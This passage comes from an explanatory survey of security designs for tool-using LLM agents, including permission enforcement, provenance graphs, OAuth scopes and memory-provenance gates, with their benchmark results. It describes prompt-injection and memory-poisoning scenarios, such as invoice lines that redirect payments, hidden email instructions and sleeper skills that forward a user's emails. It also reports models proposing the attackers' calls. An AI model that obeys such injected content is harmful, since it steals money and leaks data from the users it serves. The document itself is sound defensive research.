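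The comparison on AgentDojo also included Progent, a system that checks tool calls against rules the model generates at run time. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of tasks without attacks and 59.64% under attack, while AgentCap completed 78.35% and 74.88%. Attacks also succeeded less often against AgentCap. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao explain that Progent's rules often allow only the argument values that the model expected from the task, so they block legitimate values that it didn't anticipate. But AgentCap had an advantage, because people who could see the tasks had written its policies in advance.

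### Why vetting a tool in advance may not be enough

*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) shows when a reviewer cannot establish that a tool is safe by examining it once before installation, so that every call has to be checked. Its example is a skill for sending email. The skill's code always sends whatever message the model writes, and written instructions tell the model how to write it. The safe and leaking versions have the same code and interface but different instructions. In the safe version, the instructions supply a fixed template, while in the leaking version they tell the model to copy a password or other credential from its context into the message.

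Suppose a reviewer examines only the code and the interface. The argument is as follows:

1. The reviewer's decision can depend only on the evidence available.
2. Both versions produce the same evidence, so the reviewer must treat them alike.
3. If the reviewer removes the run-time check on outgoing email for both, the leaking version can send out a credential.
4. A reviewer who never wrongly removes a check must therefore keep it for both.

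This reasoning applies only when the evidence is the same. A careful reader of the instructions could tell these two versions apart, and Li and colleagues don't claim that every kind of review fails. However, automated reviews of written instructions can miss a rewording that changes what the model does. The attacker also writes the instructions, so a reviewer who relies on them is trusting the attacker's description of the tool.

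The system has much more evidence just before a call runs. It then has the actual arguments, the user's request and a record of what the agent has read, and it can still stop the call.

### How PACE checks a call

PACE stands for Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement. It checks each call in these steps:

1. It freezes the proposed call, so that the arguments can't change during the check.
2. It adds the call to a provenance graph, which is a network of data, resources, operations and outside effects. Arrows show how data moved between them. If an argument matches a value already in the graph, PACE connects the argument to that value's history.
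3. It searches for paths from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. If there are any, it finds the cheapest cut, meaning a set of arrows whose removal breaks all those paths.
4. It separately works out what the call would do and compares those effects with capabilities derived from the user's request. Text from the model can't create or widen these capabilities.
5. It allows, changes or blocks the call, and records the outcome for later checks.

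In the invoice theft, a path runs from the file to the account number, then to the payment operation and finally to the money leaving the bank. PACE can't undo the agent's reading of the file, so it can cut only the arrows that belong to the current call. Let A* be the set of arrows into the payment from arguments that untrusted or secret data has reached, and let e be the arrow from the payment to its outside effect. A set of cuts S breaks every unsafe path exactly when:

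e ∈ S or A* ⊆ S

PACE must either block the payment or cut off every affected argument. Changing an argument that the model chose is rarely safe, so PACE usually proposes to block. In one test on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, it proposed cuts for 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls but never carried one out by rewriting an argument.

The graph can also miss connections. PACE recognises exact copies of protected data and a fixed set of re-encodings, such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and symbols. It doesn't reliably recognise protected data that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

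### The certified version and the tested version

Li and colleagues describe two configurations. In the certified one, PACE-C, the final action must preserve the cut, and the final call must pass the check on its effects. They prove that PACE-C breaks the unsafe paths in its graph if the graph, labels and tool descriptions are complete and the system carries out the cut. This is weaker than proving that no secret can leak, because the proof doesn't cover paths missing from the graph.

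All the experiments used PACE-P, which is weaker in three ways:

- If the path check proposes to block a call but the effect check accepts it, PACE-P can restore the call. The untrusted data then still reaches the effect.
- It can make a repair that the developer declared in advance and send the repaired call without checking it again.
- It can allow a low-impact call even if the user's request doesn't authorise it or its budget has run out. Such a call must have reversible effects, send nothing out and leave no lasting side effects.

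The test scores are therefore not evidence of how well PACE-C works, and the proofs don't cover everything that PACE-P did in the tests.

### Tests of PACE

Li and colleagues tested PACE-P on eight benchmarks with gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B. They made 79 comparisons of attack success rates, each covering one group of attacks on one model. PACE-P had the lowest rate in 62, tied for the lowest in 14 and did worse than another defence in three. Across the full benchmarks, its utility was never more than three percentage points below that of an undefended agent. On WASP, the web-browsing test, utility rose by 8 to 14 points.

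The lowest attack success rate in a column was not always low. On AgentDojo, the most successful group of attacks still worked 8.11% of the time against gpt-5.6-luna, compared with 100% without a defence. On the strengthened InjecAgent attacks, the same model's rate fell only from 50.5% to 30.77%.

Rankings like these also depend on how well the researchers adapted the competing defences. On WASP, their version of FIDES allowed more attacks than no defence did, with every model. With Qwen, 40.48% of attacks succeeded under FIDES and 19.05% without a defence. Kolluri and colleagues had reported that Prudentia, which builds on FIDES, stopped every WASP attack. The two teams used different models and settings, but such a large gap suggests that the adaptation affected the result.

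A smaller test used attacks that adapted to the defence. Its 30 targets came from AgentDojo, and all were actions that the user's request didn't authorise. An automated search had up to 50 attempts at each target. It succeeded on 21 targets against an undefended agent and on none against PACE-P, which blocked all 157 of the attacker's calls that reached it. With only 30 targets, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate against PACE-P extends to 11.4%. The test used one model and three of AgentDojo's environments, and it didn't cover attacks that stay within the user's request.

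Li and colleagues also tested PACE with different parts switched on and off, in 1,167 cases with Qwen. In this table, PASB is a test of attacks on a personal assistant. The full version of PACE includes a third component that reduces unnecessary refusals.

| Checks in use | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn utility | PASB attacks | PASB utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
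| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% | 41.4% | 100% |
| Paths only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 31.0% | 0% |
| Effects only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Full PACE-P | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 100% |

The path check alone made the agent almost useless, because agents constantly use outside data in legitimate calls. The effect check provided most of the security and preserved much more utility. Some smaller combinations were as secure as the full version, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the full version to be more secure. These results don't show that provenance is unnecessary, because the effect check also uses the origins of individual arguments.

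Full PACE-P lost 9.6 points of utility on the AgentDojo cases in this experiment and half its utility on the AgentDyn cases, so the three-point limit doesn't hold for every mix of tasks. PACE-C can't restore calls that the path check blocks, and its utility might be close to the low figures for that check alone.

### Permission for the value, the effect and the call

A payment can have the right recipient and amount and still be wrong. Suppose the agent has already paid the plumber, and a line in the invoice says that the payment failed and must be sent again. The user authorised a payment to that account, but not two. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes a system, CXI, that requires three kinds of authority for every action:

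- **Field authority** covers each sensitive argument. The value must come from a trusted source, or trusted code must have approved it for that particular argument.
- **Effect authority** covers content that a tool will interpret, such as a database command or a change to a program. Trusted code must approve the exact effect.
- **Invocation authority** covers the call itself, including whether it may happen now, happen again or run as part of a batch.

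CXI ties all three to a cryptographic fingerprint of the action, so any change to the action after approval invalidates the approval. It also uses up the invocation permission before the call runs, so the second payment to the plumber would need a new permission, which the line in the invoice couldn't supply.

Untrusted text can contain useful facts. For example, a log from a failed software test may contain the name of the file that caused the failure. Trusted code can check that the file belongs to the project and approve its path for use only as the file argument. Text from the log still can't be used to choose which tool to run or to mark a change as approved. A payment system could similarly approve an account number from an invoice after matching it to a saved payee.

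CXI tracks what influenced a choice as well as where the text of a value came from. In the example of the former landlord, the account number is in a trusted list, but the invoice led the agent to choose it. CXI would therefore treat the recipient as untrusted and refuse the payment, whereas a rule that only compares values would accept it.

Santos-Grueiro used 20 attack cases to compare CXI with simplified versions that lacked some of these checks. A version that checked the provenance of arguments rejected 12 attacks, and one that used capabilities for individual fields but kept no record of calls rejected 10. CXI rejected all 20 and allowed all six legitimate cases. Santos-Grueiro chose the cases to expose particular weaknesses, so the counts don't show how common each weakness is. But they support the point of the four-case table, because capabilities and provenance checks each missed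 attacks when used alone.

In 400 trials on coding tasks with a live model, CXI allowed no unauthorised actions and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. Of the other 169 trials, 73 failed because the system couldn't parse the model's output and 61 because the proposed effect wasn't authorised. In the remaining 35, the authorised action ran but didn't solve the task. On AgentDojo, agents safely completed 199 of 720 trials. That total combines six defence settings, so it isn't comparable with AgentCap's utility.

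The policies took considerable work. They covered 149 fields across 24 places where an agent could cause an outside effect. An audit of the first version found 18 problems, nine of them serious. The problems included missing labels on content that could change what a tool did, and approvals that didn't specify which argument they applied to. Santos-Grueiro corrected these problems before finalising the policies. Similar gaps let some attacks through AgentCap.

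### Enforcement, approval and taint tracking on small models

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, ran the same attacks against several defences on two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both are open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. There were 13 tasks and 156 attacked trials for each combination of model and defence. This table shows how often the attacker's goal was carried out:

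| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions for the task and a confidentiality rule | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| Marked untrusted text and an attack detector | 10% | 0% |

With permissions limited to the task, the two models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of trials. The enforcement program stopped nearly all of these calls, so its success didn't depend on the models detecting the attacks. The larger model completed 99% of benign tasks with or without the program. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71% because the program blocked some of the model's own mistakes.

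All 14 attacks that got through involved the same task, in which the agent had permission to write a report on pressure readings and wrote a false one. The policy could control where the report went but not whether it was true. The attack rates were also low partly because the program's permissions matched the list of authorised actions that the researchers used for scoring. The result shows what enforcement can do with an almost ideal policy, not how easily a developer could write one. Aljumaily and colleagues say that the approach doesn't help when a legitimate argument comes from untrusted data, as the plumber's account number does.

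The hardened checks looked no better than the simple ones because the models mostly copied the attacker's arguments unchanged. In a separate test, the researchers tried 33 variants designed to evade the checks, for example by adding an extra recipient or using a file path that leads out of the permitted directory. The simple checks admitted 18 variants, the hardened checks admitted 6, and the permissions for the task admitted only 1. The detector's perfect score with the larger model should be treated with similar caution, because nobody had adapted the attacks to evade it. With the smaller model, the detector also reduced the share of benign tasks completed to 37%.

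Aljumaily and colleagues tested human approval and taint tracking only in simulation. They assumed that a reviewer starts by catching 90% of harmful requests and becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. When a fully compromised model kept trying, approval and taint tracking without an enforcement program allowed a severe action in every trial. Even with a reviewer who never tired, this happened in 92.6% of trials, because each new request was another chance for a mistake. Allowing one approval request per trial and automatically refusing everything after it reduced the rate to 17.3%.

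Approval was more useful when added to task-specific permissions, which on their own prevented every severe action in the simulation. Once untrusted data had entered the session, the system asked for approval of most remaining actions. This reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale but added 0.57 approval requests per benign task. If taint tracking failed completely, harm returned to 0.69, the level with permissions alone.

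## Who sets an agent's permissions, and what do deployed products enforce?

Aljumaily and colleagues tested enforcement with an almost ideal policy. Outside an experiment, the agent's developer can write the policy, an organisation can reuse its access rules for staff, a language model can write rules for each task, or the user can decide what to allow.

| Who sets the policy | What they know | Typical mistake | Who answers for it |
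|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The tools and what their arguments do | Overlooking an argument or a task | The developer |
| Organisation | Which employees may see which records | Letting the agent use everything the employee may see | Administrators and the data's owners |
| Model | The user's request and the tool descriptions | Writing rules that are too broad or too narrow | Whoever deployed the model or approved its rules |
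| User | What the request meant | Approving too much | The user, who may also bear the loss |

### Developers and organisations

Even specialists leave gaps when they write policies by hand. AgentCap's policies left arguments unprotected, and the first version of CXI's had 18 problems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a least-privilege policy has to cover: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments are acceptable, how much of the result the model receives, and how much authority a sub-agent gets. A developer can choose the tools before any request arrives, but whether a step needs one of them, and with which arguments, depends on the request.

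Many agents are limited to the tools a developer chose, but nothing checks whether each call to those tools is authorised. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that this was the default in the common agent frameworks it audited, which are software libraries developers use to build agents. An assistant built this way with a payment tool could pay anyone. The finding applies only to the audited frameworks, and a developer can add the missing check.

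Organisations usually have detailed rules about which employees may see which records, but they wrote those rules for people. An employee with access to 10,000 customer files might open a few in a day, whereas an agent could read them all because of one hidden instruction. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief of Immuta, which sells data-access software, argues that an agent should not inherit all of its user's access. He adds that security teams often don't know whether a dataset is appropriate for a task, and that the data's owners should help decide.

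Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes combining an organisation's rules with narrower ones for each task. The employee's role sets an upper limit, a classifier selects the permissions the task needs, and the organisation's policies prohibit dangerous combinations. A mistake by the classifier could give the agent more permissions than the task needs, but never more than the role allows.

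### Rules that a model writes

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the rules for each task and revise them as the agent works. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, with conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email:

1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
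2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes to allow tools for reading email, looking up the account and sending Slack messages.
3. The lookup shows that the user's Slack name is alice. The model proposes to allow Slack messages only to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model, it may propose to allow the tool for sending email.

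In steps 2 and 4, the model requests more permissions because of something in an email, and only one of the requests is legitimate. Progent doesn't try to tell them apart. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be satisfied, to check whether the proposed policy would allow any call that the current one does not. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

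A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Suppose the current policy allows payments of up to 100 euros. A new limit of 50 would take effect automatically. If the model proposed a limit of 200, the solver would find a newly permitted call, such as a payment of 150, and Progent would require approval. Removing three tools and adding one also counts as an expansion, because the added tool makes new calls possible.

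Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can shrink but not grow between approvals. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had warned that hidden instructions could make Progent's updates loosen its rules. That criticism probably concerned an earlier version of Progent, and the solver's check addresses it as long as the approver doesn't accept everything.

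The guarantee is only as good as the first policy, which takes effect without review under the automatic settings. In the plumber's invoice example, the user's request doesn't include an account number, so the model might first allow payments to any recipient. After reading the invoice, it could propose allowing payments only to the stranger's account. Because this narrows the policy, Progent would accept it automatically, and the theft would go through without breaking the guarantee. If the first policy allowed no payments, Progent would ask for approval later, but the approver would still need to know whose account it was.

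Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% when GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the rules. Shi and colleagues report that Progent preserved utility, although it completed fewer tasks than AgentCap in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's comparison. In the main test, Progent automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore couldn't block anything, and the result mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules.

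Using only the first policy, with no updates, reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest rate of the automatic settings. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, though an ordinary user might be less careful than a reviewer in a security experiment. Only 6% of proposed updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

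On Agent Security Bench, another collection of attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could identify such attack tools without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

Progent also lets an organisation, a developer and a user each add a layer of fixed rules, and it checks the layers in order of priority. A lower layer can't allow a call that a higher one forbids. But once a higher layer explicitly allows a call, Progent doesn't check the layers below it, so if the organisation's layer ranks above the user's, the user can't forbid a call that the organisation explicitly allows.

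### The smallest permissions for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses permissions that services have already defined. With OAuth, a user can give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives a token with one or more scopes, each of which permits a fixed set of operations. Google Calendar has 17 scopes for 37 operations, and an application can get permission for 24 of those operations in more than one way.

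When an agent submits a plan, MiniScope looks for the smallest set of scopes that covers every call in it. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. If xᵥ is 1 when MiniScope selects scope v and 0 when it doesn't, the problem is to:

minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

while selecting at least one scope that permits each call. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse answer. Suppose a plan contains two calls. Scope A permits the first call and four other operations, B permits the second and five others, and C permits both calls and six others. A and B together cost 11, while C alone costs 8, so MiniScope selects C.

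But C is the smallest only by this measure. If A and B shared four operations, together they would permit seven different operations, fewer than C's eight. MiniScope would still select C because the formula counts the shared operations twice. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is always a single best answer.

The number of operations a scope permits can also be a poor measure of its sensitivity. MiniScope treats Google Calendar's general scope for reading events as narrower than the scope for reading only public events, because the general scope permits fewer operations. MiniScope might therefore request access to private events for a task that needs only public ones.

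If the plan needs new scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can refuse or allow them once, for the session, or always. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and adds them to a call only after checking that the granted scopes permit it. In one example, a user asks an agent that can so far only read email to reply to a message, which contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope then asks the user for full access to Gmail. The user refuses, which protects the email but also prevents the reply.

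MiniScope can't stop an injected call that uses a scope the user has already granted. If that scope allows payments, the call can make the agent pay a stranger. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an extension could restrict permissions to particular recipients, but they worry about overwhelming users with permission requests.

MiniScope also tested how five language models chose scopes for the same plans. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's answer 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. The first three usually erred by granting too much. But MiniScope's own cost formula determined which answers were right, so a model could be marked wrong for choosing the scope for public events.

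Zhu and colleagues then examined connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. Six requested more permission than their listed actions needed:

| Connector | Operations permitted by the requested scopes | Operations permitted by MiniScope's choice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
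| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors had only features for reading data but requested permission to change and delete it. The extra permission requested by Claude's Google Drive connector was optional. These results are from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

### What users choose to share

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope without real users. They simulated three months of Gmail requests and reported that users would have to confirm 18% to 60% of them, depending on their habits. The simulation can't show whether people would make good decisions.

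Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked people to make similar choices in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and removed two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a futuristic personal assistant and answered 20 questions about whether it could share certain data with a tool. They could choose to share always, share but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share. Five questions included data that the task didn't need, and every question came with a warning that it might include such data.

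The paper reports that 95.1% of participants chose automatic sharing at least once. It also reports 82.8%, which seems to cover only questions without unnecessary data, but it doesn't clearly explain the difference. On average, participants chose automatic sharing in 33.8% of decisions, with rates from 22.2% in finance to 55.6% in entertainment.

Almost all participants (97.0%) shared data the task didn't need at least once, and 90% did so in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. They overshared partly because they misjudged what the task required. They shared unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they thought the items were necessary, and still about 38% of the time when they recognised that they weren't. Most participants (91.1%) also withheld necessary data at least once. They withheld social security numbers in about 46% of cases where the agent needed them.

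No real data was at risk, which may have made participants more willing to share, but the warnings and some opening questions about privacy probably made them more careful than usual. The researchers decided what each task needed, so a participant who shared something else for a sensible reason would still count as oversharing.

Wu and colleagues propose a model that learns a user's preferences and makes these decisions automatically. It predicted participants' choices with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when it decided only the cases where it was most confident. These figures measure how often the model matched participants' choices, not whether those choices were good, so a model that perfectly copied someone who overshares would also overshare.

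### Permission for each item and recipient

Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, describe GAAP, a system that asks whether a particular recipient may have a particular piece of data. If a user asks an agent to check in for a flight, the process is as follows:

1. GAAP keeps the user's private details in a database and gives the model only their names, such as "date of birth".
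2. The model writes a plan in a simple language made up of tool calls and if-statements.
3. GAAP runs the plan. It labels each private value with its name and uses taint tracking to follow the labels through the plan.
4. Before each tool call, GAAP works out who would receive the data and checks whether the user has already allowed or refused this. If not, it asks, and can save the answer for next time.

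Step 4 requires a description of each tool. The description of an email tool, for example, would state that sending an email discloses its contents to both the email provider and the recipient. Stanley and colleagues expect volunteers to write and check these descriptions as an open-source project. Without a description, GAAP assumes that a service might return any data it has ever received.

GAAP also keeps a log of past disclosures. If the user later asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, the confirmation might include the passport number the agent used at check-in. GAAP finds the earlier disclosure in its log and asks the user whether the friend may have the passport number. Without the log, the user would have to notice the number in the confirmation.

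GAAP's labels cover decisions that depend on private data, which FIDES's guarantee does not. In the earlier medical appointment example, GAAP would give the calendar entry the test result's label because the choice of doctor depended on that result. If GAAP refuses a call, it also labels the error message so that an attacker can't learn anything from the refusal.

This protection doesn't depend on a trustworthy model or a safe prompt. GAAP treats even the model's provider as an outside recipient that needs permission to see private data. Stanley and colleagues report that it blocked every disclosure attack in their tests and reduced task completion by at most 10%. However, GAAP doesn't protect anything users type into their prompts, so it relies on them to leave private details out.

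GAAP protects confidentiality but not integrity. The line in the plumber's invoice could still redirect the payment if the bank already had permission to receive everything in the request. GAAP also enforces the user's decisions even when they are bad. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that people would approve some unnecessary disclosures, and a saved approval would apply to later tasks until the user changed it.

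### OAuth, MCP and requests for approval

Products differ in how often they ask the user for approval. Zhu and colleagues found four patterns in late 2025. Claude asked before every call to a tool on a custom MCP server and showed the arguments. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran low-risk actions automatically and asked about riskier ones, such as using the network. The ChatGPT and Claude connectors asked once, when the user first connected an account. Agents that people built with their own tools often didn't ask at all.

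A one-time approval usually gives the agent an OAuth token, and MCP's authorisation rules are based on OAuth. A June 2025 revision of the MCP specification required an agent's software to name the intended server when requesting a token, and required servers to reject tokens meant for other servers. A malicious calendar server therefore can't take the token it receives and use it at the user's bank. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that the 2026 specification recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed, and requires servers to recognise that a broad scope includes narrower ones.

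These rules help ensure that the right server receives a token with enough permission, but they include no standard check on why the agent is making a call or where its arguments came from. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, but not a particular amount or recipient.

The paper proposes PAuth, which uses the user's request to limit both the operations an agent can perform and their arguments. On the paper's own benchmark, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a request can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could lead PAuth to grant more permissions than the user intended. It adds that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as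 blocked attacks.

### AWS and the user's identity

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a set of services for running agents called Bedrock AgentCore. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, published in August 2026, explains how to make an agent follow an organisation's existing access rules. In its example, the sales and finance departments use the same agent, but Sales may see only contracts and other sales records, while Finance may see only invoices and other financial records. When a sales employee asks for customer contracts, the process is as follows:

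1. The employee signs in, and the login service issues a signed token that gives the employee's department as Sales.
2. AgentCore checks the token and confirms that this department may use the agent.
3. The agent sends the token to another AWS service, which checks it and returns temporary credentials tagged with the department. In the sample code, these last 15 minutes.
4. The agent uses the credentials to query the database. AWS's access-control system compares the tag with the department under which the records are stored, and allows the query only if they match.

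Suppose a hidden instruction makes the agent request Finance's invoices. The agent can't read the database with its own account, and it can't change the department in the token without invalidating the signature, so the access-control system refuses the query regardless of what the model writes.

The protection is weaker for documents in Bedrock Knowledge Bases, AWS's document search service. The agent's code adds a filter for the user's department to each search, but the access-control system can't check that filter. A hidden instruction shouldn't be able to remove the filter, because ordinary code adds it, but a bug in that code could expose other departments' documents. AWS suggests separate knowledge bases for departments that need stricter isolation.

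For outside services such as Salesforce, which manages customer records, AgentCore uses RFC 8693, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, to exchange the user's token for one the service accepts. Salesforce then applies its own rules about what the user may see. The standard lets a request include a second token that identifies whoever is acting for the user, but AWS's example omits it. Salesforce may therefore be unable to distinguish the agent from the user, a problem that South and colleagues' delegation tokens would address.

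Most of these are working services, but a customer still has to define the departments, write the database policy and configure the agent to pass on the user's token. AWS also provides a vault for users' access tokens as part of AgentCore.

The design also depends on the organisation's rules suiting agents. The temporary credentials let the agent read any record in the Sales section, even if the employee asked about only one contract. This is still ambient authority, though over one department's records instead of the whole database. Scott suggests asking vendors what happens when an authorised agent requests data that its task doesn't need; in this example, the database would supply it.

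These access rules also don't control what the agent does with the data afterwards. Suppose one of the contracts contains a hidden instruction to email all the contracts to a competitor. The employee is allowed to see the contracts, so the database correctly returns them. If the agent also has permission to send email, it can then follow the instruction. The database policy allows the agent only to read data, but it doesn't restrict the email tool.

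FIDES's confidentiality rule would stop the email to the competitor if the contracts had labels. The organisation could base the labels on the database's record of which department may see each contract. But the rule would also stop the agent from sending a contract to the customer who has to sign it, unless somebody had listed that customer as a permitted reader.

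## How is provenance kept across sessions, memory and several agents?

Many agents save notes to long-term memory for later conversations. Suppose the user asks the assistant how to pay the plumber, and the assistant finds a web page that a stranger controls. The page gives the stranger's account number as the plumber's, and the assistant saves a one-line summary of it. A week later, the user asks it to pay the plumber's invoice. The assistant searches its memory and finds the account number in what appears to be its own note.

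A false account number is enough for this, so the stranger doesn't need a hidden instruction. The note also looks like the independent source that the invoice payment lacked earlier. If a system treats the agent's memory as trusted, AgentCap's rule for protected arguments would accept the stranger's number. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tracking provenance through persistent memory to future work.

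### What to store with a note

When an agent reads an untrusted web page and then saves a note to memory, the system should save the note's integrity and confidentiality labels with its text. As in FIDES, these labels combine the restrictions on everything in the conversation, so the web page makes the note untrusted. If the conversation also included the user's bank balance, only the user and the bank may read the note, even if the balance doesn't appear in it.

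Without the integrity label, the assistant would treat a stranger's claim as its own knowledge in the next session, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient would allow the payment. Without the confidentiality label, the assistant could send a private note to the plumber. The system should also record which page the note came from, so that a user who learns that the page was fraudulent can find the notes based on it.

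*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, recommends storing still more, including the time, the agent that wrote the note, the evidence for it, how the agent transformed that evidence, and any later revisions. It also recommends that systems distinguish direct observations from facts extracted from a document and from the agent's own inferences. When an agent retrieves a note, the system should record the search that found it and the actions that followed. If the note later proves false or out of date, the system can find the payments and other notes it affected.

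Current memory systems fall well short of this. All seven that Wang and colleagues reviewed at least partly supported recording how notes are written and retrieved, but none fully supported handling conflicts between notes or checking notes against evidence. Security tools such as FIDES and NeuroTaint did better, but Wang and colleagues conclude that the information these tools compute doesn't last beyond the session. NeuroTaint seems to be at least a partial exception, since Cai and colleagues designed it to save a record of origin with the agent's notes.

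### A gate for always-on agents

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examines this problem in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two agents that run continuously on their owner's computer. Each combines messaging, memory, scheduled jobs and access to the computer under the owner's account, and each can write its own skills.

The attacker in the paper's threat model is someone the owner doesn't personally trust but whose content the owner lets in, such as an email sender, a member of a group chat or someone who wrote a web page. The attacker has no access to the computer and no help from the model's provider. The content persists as a note, a skill, a file or a scheduled job, and takes effect later, often through a different channel. In the paper's fictional opening scenario, a member of a group chat asks an agent to install a skill for morning news. Three weeks later,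 when the owner asks for a tax summary, the agent also forwards the owner's last 50 emails to a stranger.

Maloyan and Namiot propose to stop such actions at a gate outside the model, which works as follows:

1. When content arrives, the program that receives it attaches a tag with the channel, the sender and the device. The model can't edit these tags.
2. When the agent creates a note or a skill, the new item inherits the tags of everything that contributed to it.
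3. When the agent reads the note in a later session, the note's tags apply to that session too.
4. When the model proposes a consequential action, the gate collects the tags of everything the model has read since the session began. The text of the proposed call inherits all of them, so the model can't remove a tag by rewording the content.
5. The gate allows the action only if all the sources are trusted or the owner has approved that exact action.

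Consequential actions include sending messages, using the network, changing skills, scheduling jobs and writing files outside a temporary area. If Π is the set of sources that contributed to an action and T is the set that the owner trusts, step 5 requires:

Π ⊆ T, or a valid approval from the owner

In the plumber example, Π contains the owner and the web page, but T contains only the owner, so the gate would refuse the payment until the owner approved it. It also refuses any action with an input of unknown origin.

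The owner gives approval on a separate device that the model can't control. Each approval expires, works only once and includes a fingerprint of the action, so it doesn't apply if the recipient changes. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that these details matter. The first version of its system checked only a description of the intended action, so someone could get approval for one action and then substitute another. A later version allowed approvals to be reused and blocked 77.8% of attacks in the relevant test. Making each approval single-use raised this to 100%.

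### Results for the gate

OpenClaw puts markers around untrusted content and warns the model about it. Maloyan and Namiot gave a model this warning, a saved note based on an attacker's email, and a request from the owner that relied on the note. In 19 of 20 trials, the model proposed a scheduled job that would contact the attacker's address. It did so in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version. These results show that the warning is unreliable, but not how often such attacks succeed in general, because the trials used one unnamed model and one scenario.

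The evidence for the gate itself is a proof and 42 software tests. Thirteen tests only confirm that particular lines exist in OpenClaw's code. Three others connect the gate to a simplified copy of OpenClaw's scheduler, using five of the full design's ten checkpoints. In these three, the gate refused the attacker's job and allowed a job based only on the owner's instructions.

The proof shows that every action the gate allows has only trusted sources or a valid approval. It relies on seven assumptions, including that every read and write passes through a checkpoint. A skill that could reach the network in some other way would bypass the gate, so Maloyan and Namiot also require a sandbox around the agent. The proof doesn't show that approved actions are safe, since an owner could overlook a wrong address in a long description.

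Maloyan and Namiot haven't yet measured how many attacks the gate stops or how many legitimate tasks it interrupts, but they plan a larger study of both. Interruptions could be frequent, because a single untrusted note makes every later consequential action in the session require approval. This is the over-tainting problem of FIDES extended across sessions.

### Logs and provenance graphs

If the payment has already gone to the stranger, someone will need to work out why. A log lists events in order, so it might show that the assistant read a web page on 1 June, saved a note a minute later and made a payment on 8 June. It doesn't show whether the payment depended on the note, because the user might have typed the account number. A provenance record also includes the connections between events, usually as a graph.

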